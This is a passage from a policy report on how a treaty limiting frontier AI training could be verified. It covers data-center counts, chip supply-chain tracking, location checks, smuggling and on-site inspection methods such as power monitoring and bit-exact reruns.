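| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 17,000 | Nearly every listed site, and possibly hundreds more |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 84,000 | Perhaps 40 to 100, and at most about 290 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for late 2026) | 840,000 | Two on the list |

The number of places to inspect therefore depends more on where a treaty sets its threshold than on how many data centers exist. A threshold that covers only the very largest training runs would involve a few campuses whose locations are public, while one low enough to cover models like those from one or two years ago could involve a thousand sites.

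The 100-day run length is also a convention. A developer with 42,000 H100-equivalents could finish the Grok 4 run in 200 days, if neither rivals nor inspectors forced it to stop sooner. But a site with enough chips may not be able to use them all for one run, because the owner may not have linked the buildings or may need most of the capacity to serve customers.

### Owners and users

Ownership is more concentrated than location. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. All five companies are under US jurisdiction and could declare most of the relevant hardware, which would make the early stages of an inspection system much easier. Relying on their declarations would also give the companies and the US government a lot of influence over how the system worked.

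The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading developers had available in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
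|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers' share was probably under half.

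Much of the rest has little to do with frontier models. Meta uses large numbers of chips to choose what people see on Instagram, and Google rents many of its own to outside customers. Smaller developers and anyone running an open model also need chips. Even OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. Inspectors who visited every large AI data center would therefore spend much of their time on chips that a treaty on frontier training wasn't meant to control. They would need a way to tell which chips were being used for frontier training without reading customers' data.

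Knowing who owns a data center isn't enough to know who is training a model there. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, although both belong to a competitor. Such arrangements are often secret, and a new contract can change a building's user overnight without changing anything visible from above. An enforcer would need rental records to identify the developer behind a training run. Where thousands of small customers share a site, those records contain information about individual people.

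### China

China's facilities are the hardest to count. In September, only three of the 86 sites in the database were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low number to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources.

Chinese figures suggest a much larger number. In 2023 China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers", according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025). Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that companies have built dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou, including Huawei's largest. But these counts mix ordinary data centers with AI ones and finished buildings with planned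 ones, and they don't measure how much AI compute each site holds.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most careful public study of a single site. The campus, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because its roofs have few or no cooling towers, from which they concluded that powerful AI chips were unlikely to be there. That left four buildings with dense cooling and a combined 286 MW.

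They then looked for signs that the buildings were running, and found them at three of the four. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which suggested that the blades were turning. The researchers estimated that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on the company's chip sales when each building opened. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

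Cottier and Bye put Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the latest figures put the share between 5% and 6%. Horinger is still among the largest known AI data centers in China. In a broad search of the major hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, one of these has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and is projected to have 388,000 in late 2027. It possibly serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to the same source.

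The interval for Horinger includes the 84,000 needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days, so even after months of work with high-resolution images, outsiders cannot say whether one of China's best-studied AI sites is large enough to do it. An inspector allowed inside to count the racks could settle the question quickly. The study supports the claim that large sites are visible from above, but it shows that a treaty could not rely on satellites alone.

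Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s. The New Carlisle data center in the United States alone has more compute than that. Chinese companies also have older Huawei chips and many Nvidia chips, but if China really has hundreds of AI data centers, most of them must be small by American standards. Inspecting China could then take more visits than inspecting a country with more compute in fewer buildings.

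Chinese developers also use chips outside China. Foreign cloud services give them remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, and the figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post reporting relayed by Avdeev's Russian-language article for ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A million is about twelve times what Horinger has. Inspections would catch this compute only in the countries that host the data centers, not in China.

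### Is compute becoming more concentrated?

Ownership of AI compute became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, as the five largest owners' share of the world total rose from 63% to 71%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that, over a longer period, private companies also overtook governments and universities as owners. The trend toward the top five may be changing. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that growth in its data-center sales came mainly from other customers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of those sales to 53%. But a single quarter's sales have little effect on the total stock, and Nvidia's figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make themselves.

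Compute use is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustrative calculation, not a forecast, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a 20% share and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Investors would have to keep funding that growth.

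The record for compute at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year. That is slightly faster than the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025, but slower than the largest training runs, whose compute grows fivefold each year. If the largest data centers and training runs keep growing at these rates, the runs will eventually become too large for any one campus, and developers will have to run them for longer or split them between sites.

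This does not mean that the number of sites above a fixed threshold is falling. The projections in Globaia's copy of the database put the same 86 sites at about 64 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030, an average of 740,000 each. A site of that size could repeat the Grok 4 training run in eleven days.

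## How much can be tracked through the chip supply chain?

Inspectors cannot tell from a list of data centers which ones it omits. One way to check is to count AI chips as factories make them and compare the total with the number found in declared data centers. This works well only if few companies make the chips and officials can track each chip after its first sale.

### From lithography machine to server

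Chip production depends on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it ships a few dozen of them a year.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make processors. The MIRI draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, as of 2025. Most AI chips came from versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, according to the draft, although Google and Amazon also design large numbers for their own data centers.

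An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. TSMC does most of the packaging, the step in which the processor and memory are mounted on a shared base. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

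Inspectors could take a count at any of these steps:

| Step | Who controls it | What a count would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | A limit on how many advanced chips a country can make with them | What the machines are making, and the output of older machines |
| Processors | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced | How many AI processors exist, and who ordered them | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |
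| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A limit on the number of finished AI chips | Memory that buyers stockpiled earlier |
| Packaging and testing | Mainly TSMC | How many working chips there are, with serial numbers | Where they go next |
| Servers | Foxconn, Dell, Super Micro and others | Which chips are in which server, and the first buyer | Later resales |
| Installation | Data-center owners | Which chips have reached a declared building | Chips that nobody declared |

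The counts are most useful when compared with each other. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a million stacks are enough for 200,000 chips. If memory makers shipped a million stacks and the packaging plant reported only 180,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000 stacks. Some would be defective, but the plant would have to show those to the inspectors. A company that wanted to hide chips would need false records at several other companies, often in other countries.

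Tracking up to this point is industrial inspection, because it covers perhaps a dozen large manufacturers and reveals nothing about private individuals.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the MIRI draft would make this kind of monitoring compulsory. A technical body run by the member states would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and memory and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the body could monitor it.

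Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the technical body tracking each sale. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require the consent of the agreement's executive council, initially the United States and China. Chips last only a few years, but a country that bought the equipment and then left the agreement could keep making new ones for many years. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile enough to race ahead after withdrawing.

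Another, much broader clause would require members to get authorization before selling non-members any chip made on a 28-nanometer or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If many countries stayed out of the treaty, officials would have to license a large part of the world's electronics trade. That would be a far bigger task than watching a few factories in Taiwan, though it would not be surveillance of people.

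Taiwan could not simply sign the agreement, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. The MIRI team suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. Inspectors should at least be able to recognize AI chips easily, since current ones have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. A factory that makes both AI chips and phone chips could keep making phone chips without restriction.

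### Registries and location checks

After the first sale, tracking depends on a chip registry, a record of who holds each AI chip and where. Article V of the MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to register its covered chip clusters, meaning any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Each entry would list the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within a country, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

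Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register anything. But many universities and small companies would, because three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to form a covered cluster.

A registry contains only what owners report, so officials would want an independent way to check it. In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

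maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least 26 milliseconds, and would take 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Singapore can answer in one or two milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

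The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that location checks could run as software on existing chips at fairly low cost and would be harder to fake than GPS. They are also much less precise than GPS. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks could therefore show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in.

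A chip that does not respond could be broken, switched off, in storage or in a smuggler's data center with no outside connection. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also respond from another device. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends combining the checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends that a single organization track where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent third party run the servers. CSET expects such a system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

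The burden on a buyer is moderate. The buyer has to run the software, keep its chips in contact with outside servers, report resales and let inspectors in when something looks wrong. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run this kind of software, its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool uses signal delay and operating data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, so most are still outside the system.

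The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that the checks do not enable government surveillance. This is largely true of the signal itself, which reveals only which chip is responding and roughly where it is. But the operating data that Nvidia's tool adds could reveal more about a customer's work, depending on what the software sends and who receives it.

Critics also argue that location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is weaker for a treaty that limits training everywhere than for export controls. Enforcing such a treaty requires knowing that the chip is in a building where inspectors can check its use, whoever the customer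 is.

### What Congress is about to require

American lawmakers are close to making some of this compulsory in order to keep advanced chips out of China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures are likely to become law, but as of December 5 they have not.

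The other two bills cover different parts of the supply chain. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The tracking rule could be weak. The Commerce Department could choose signals from the chip, inspections, or just companies' statements about where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that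 the company could do the tracking.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method but does not require them to be unannounced. A smuggler could therefore move borrowed chips into the building before the auditors arrived. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

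The Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. It would reward people who report illegal chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, lists no later action. Although the bill concerns hardware, it would rely on people watching their colleagues and customers.

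Even if Congress passes all four bills, they will fall far short of the registry a treaty needs. The tracking requirement covers only exports, but five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and keep much of it in the United States. The tracking is also meant to deny chips to China, whose cooperation the MIRI draft depends on.

### China's separate supply chain

Monitoring ASML, TSMC and the three big memory makers would not cover all AI chip production. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, because ASML has never sold EUV machines to China. These need more passes to draw fine patterns, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. Memory also limits Chinese production. Since December 2024, US rules have barred the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has been trying to catch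 up. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would put memory of its own design into its next AI chips.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei's total sales of Ascend 910C chips still amounted to only 3% to 4% of the AI compute that chip makers worldwide had sold by the end of 2025.

Some of those processors may not have been made in China. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an earlier Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, and found a processor made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government sources as saying that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors. Each 910C contains two, so that would be enough for about a million 910Cs, more than Huawei had sold by March 2026. Sales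 figures are therefore a poor measure of how much SMIC can produce. The episode also shows a limit of counting processors at the factory, since TSMC knew how many it had made but not who would end up with them.

Export controls give China a strong reason to build a chip supply chain that foreigners can't cut off, which would also leave them unable to count the chips it makes. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China did not appear to be slowing the country's push for its own hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing gaps in enforcement, a growing grey market and developers' ability to adapt their algorithms.

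For a treaty, though, whether China lets inspectors into SMIC's plants matters more than whether it makes chips. If China joined, its factories would be declared sites like TSMC's. If it stayed out, the absence of one of the two leading AI powers would be a bigger problem for the treaty than an inaccurate chip count.

### Smuggling

CSET calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching countries where US rules forbid them, including China, but says the volume is unknown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged the smuggling to China at the Senate hearing on December 3.

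Individual cases give an idea of the scale of chip smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. It also cites a New York Times report on a market vendor in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026).

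Chips in these quantities could be enough to exceed a training limit. If the chips in the Russian case were H100s, 8,000 of them running for 100 days at 35% of their top 8-bit speed could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is half of California's threshold, but nearly 50 times the 10^24 FLOP above which the MIRI draft would ban training. At the same price per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, four-fifths of what a developer would need to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days. These are upper limits on what a single developer could do, because the smugglers' customers may have split the chips among many buyers.

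So far, enforcement has relied mostly on ordinary detective work. US authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Courts are used to supervising targeted searches like these, which are based on suspicion. But the work is slow, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the responsible bureau as extremely short of resources. A treaty organization with access to factory records and more staff might do considerably better, especially if China helped stop the trade in diverted chips instead of benefiting from it.

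### Chips already sold

The biggest gap in any tracking system is the hardware that companies sold before tracking began. By the estimates in the previous section, about 32 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide in September 2026, and no public body keeps a register of them.

Even the best public totals of chips are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers them mainly from revenue, which manufacturers record when they deliver to their immediate customers. Such a customer may be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. The estimates leave out smuggled chips and assign a significant minority of compute to "other" owners. They are good enough to gauge a company's share of the market, but an inspector could not use them to show that a particular thousand chips are missing.

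If the market keeps growing, chips sold before a registry began would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. The total stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, these unregistered chips would make up at most a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But a treaty that capped chip production would slow this decline, so the older chips would stay important for longer. They would usually wear out within several years, but a secret project might need them for only a few months.

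Small gaps could matter too. If officials found 99% of the September stock, the missing 1% would be 320,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times as many as it would take to finish the Grok 4 training run in 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 170 over the same period. The owners would still have to bring the chips together, power them and keep everyone involved quiet. A site with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide, but hundreds of separate sites with 170 chips each would be much easier to hide.

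The MIRI draft proposes finding existing chips by combining mandatory declarations with distributors' sales and financial records, data on electricity use, interviews with technicians who build data centers, whistleblower tips, and intelligence work. The MIRI team considers clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that the draft's own limit of 16 chips is well within that difficult range.

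This search would affect more ordinary people if it covered smaller purchases. To find clusters of 10,000 chips, officials would mostly examine the records of large companies. The draft also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that nobody can assemble a hidden cluster from loose chips. The fastest gaming card of 2025 is less than half as fast as an H100, so a typical gamer would not be affected, but a researcher who bought two high-end chips would be. The MIRI team considered requiring all such chips and sales to be registered but decided against it, partly because it expects few chips to remain unaccounted for. If that expectation is wrong, investigators looking for small clusters will see little from outside a building, and their best lead will be a list of people who bought chips.

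## What would inspectors do inside a data center, and what would they see?

Most of the world's AI chips sit in buildings too large to hide, and their owners would have little choice but to declare them. Inspectors would then know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. Suppose a company has declared a data center with 10,000 H100s under the MIRI draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP but lets companies keep running existing models. The inspectors would have to confirm that no banned run is under way without interrupting the permitted services.

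### Declaring, counting and guarding

The inspection starts with paperwork. The company registers its chips and declares its workloads, meaning which programs it runs on which chips. The declaration proves nothing by itself, but it commits the company to a specific account, and a false account is easier to expose than a secret training run. Under the MIRI draft, owners should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because a mixed site is harder to check. Inspectors should also be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport.

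Inspectors then count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or twice that at 8-bit, and in practice they would achieve less than half as much. The count is therefore almost enough to show that this site stayed below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like California's, but it gives very little evidence of whether the site stayed below 10^24.

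In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of possible checks, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the other checks would need years of research first.

After the count, the inspectors have to make sure that the chips stay put and that nothing else leaves unnoticed. Guards can stop someone from wheeling out a server, but a model file is harder to stop, because 2,000 gigabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper (Cankaya, 2026), proposes continuously monitoring who enters the building and which machines they touch. Sensors would also detect radio signals and sounds that could carry data out. This would intrude on the company's technicians, but not on its customers.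 Cameras and resident inspectors, already routine in some other industries, can show who stood next to a server but not what it was computing.

### Telling training from inference

The same chip can train a model in the morning and run one to answer questions in the afternoon, so inspectors need to look for differences in how the chip works during each task. One difference is that the many chips in a training run have to combine their corrections to the model after every step.

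As a result, power use during training rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle, because users' requests keep joining and leaving the group that a chip is processing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a building's power supply to test whether it could detect the cycle. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed only two readings a second.

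They also tested eight disguises. The best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by between 93% and 267%. These numbers are encouraging for a cheap device outside the operator's control, but none of them came from measuring a real data center. The meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

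A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on software that had learned only from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88% until they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during each update.

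In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach, recording only the permitted work and flagging anything that didn't resemble it. On one H200, this method caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on the recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed a small amount of training into them, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor with work they know to be training.

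One false alarm in a working day is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once. But they would need evidence from a whole building before relying on this, and so far it comes only from one chip running a small model.

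A limit in FLOP also requires inspectors to know how much computing took place, and electricity is a poor guide to that. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. The same electricity bill can therefore cover a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.)

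With extra restrictions, such as letting inspectors rerun the declared work under known chip settings, the unexplained share fell as low as 6%. If that figure also applied to H100s, 6% of this site's maximum output over 100 days would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI limit. Enforcing a strict threshold therefore requires much more precise checks inside the building than enforcing a high one.

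Inspectors could avoid some of this investigation by making large-scale training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections that can be as large as the model, while an answer to a user may be a few kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips especially promising. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group but very slow ones to the outside. At 100 megabytes a second, one exchange of corrections for a model of a trillion numbers would take five and a half hours, and training involves many thousands of exchanges. Scher and Thiergart expect these limits to need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

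The threshold matters here too, because a group of 128 H100s would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP but could reach 10^24 on its own in roughly four to seven months. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and developers use the scores of its attempts to improve it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of this process is inference, so chips that appear to be running a finished model could be helping to train a new one.

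### Rerunning a sample of the work

Rerunning some of the work a company declared and comparing the results is a more reliable way to check whether the company ran what it said it did. Cankaya's working paper follows a single user request through a system that does this.

When the request reaches the data center, it passes through a network tap, a device that copies everything traveling along a cable. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the data. In practice, nobody can recover the original message from the hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company keeps the request and the answer. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to bring the matching data into a sealed room on its own site. Computers belonging to each side check the data against the hashes, run the declared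 model on the request again, and compare the new answer with the old one. If everything matches, the inspectors learn nothing else about the request or the answer.

This works best if the two answers match exactly, which engineers long considered unrealistic because of rounding. A calculator that keeps three digits turns 1,000 + 4 + 4 into 1,000 if it adds from the left, since 1,004 rounds down each time, but into 1,010 if it adds the fours first. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that when these details are known, reruns on common inference software match to the last bit, so a company could no longer blame a mismatch on random noise. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models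 that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors may not need identical hardware.

Inspectors would have to rerun only a little of the data center's work. If one answer in a thousand came from something other than the declared program, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A government that cheated would appear compliant only if none of the checks caught it.

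But a correct rerun shows only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that taps on a building's outside connections do not directly prevent hidden work, but are meant to keep its results from leaving unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add an accounting step, in which the company shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A mismatch in a rerun could mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so rival governments would need to agree in advance on how to determine the cause.

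Engineers have tested parts of this system but have not deployed the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends pilots that start with inference only, and lists large-scale manufacturing of taps as needing further study.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work to design and build. New functions inside chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. The 2026 experiments make this forecast more credible, but they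 mostly cover one chip, a small model or a simulation.

### Switching the chips off

If the treaty took effect tomorrow, inspectors could count this company's chips but could not be confident about what the chips were doing. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

A shutdown is far easier to verify than permitted use. At full load, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, excluding cooling, and with the power disconnected they draw nothing. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are off with an electricity meter, a thermal camera and seals on the switches, without learning anything about users. The owner could still expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on, but other governments would notice immediately.

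The rule would also stop permitted services. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, this company would lose about $480,000 a day in income. If governments applied the rule everywhere at once, they would shut down services that over a billion people use, which would be hard to sustain politically. The rule is more plausible as a threat that encourages owners to let inspectors install better equipment, or as a temporary measure for sites that used to train frontier models.

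The draft also lists remote shutdown as a possible method, which would let the executive council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. This would require fewer inspectors but would give the council's two initial members, the United States and China, the power to turn off other countries' data centers.

### What happens to users' messages

Most factories have little in them that belongs to the public. An AI data center processes people's medical questions, contracts, diaries and computer code, often along with files they have uploaded. How much of this a treaty would expose depends on which checks it uses:

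| Check | What inspectors collect | Exposure of users |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, guards | Serial numbers, footage of staff | None |
| Power meter for the building | Total power use, a few times a second | Practically none |
| Probe on a single chip | Electric current, many thousands of times a second | Possible, if someone analyzes the signal for content |
| Limits on connections | Speed of data links | None |
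| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | None directly, but the company must keep the originals |
| Rerunning samples | A verdict from the sealed room | Real messages enter the room, so its security is critical |
| Approving a training run | Training code and data | Direct, if the data include personal records |
| Screening for banned uses | A judgment about what users asked for | Direct, even if only software reads the messages |
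| Switching off | Proof that no power is flowing | None |

Physical sensors could still expose what users write. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. Their own results suggest a partial remedy, since the software did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. A treaty could require the slowest sensor that still works, though someone would have to test how much text it could still reveal.

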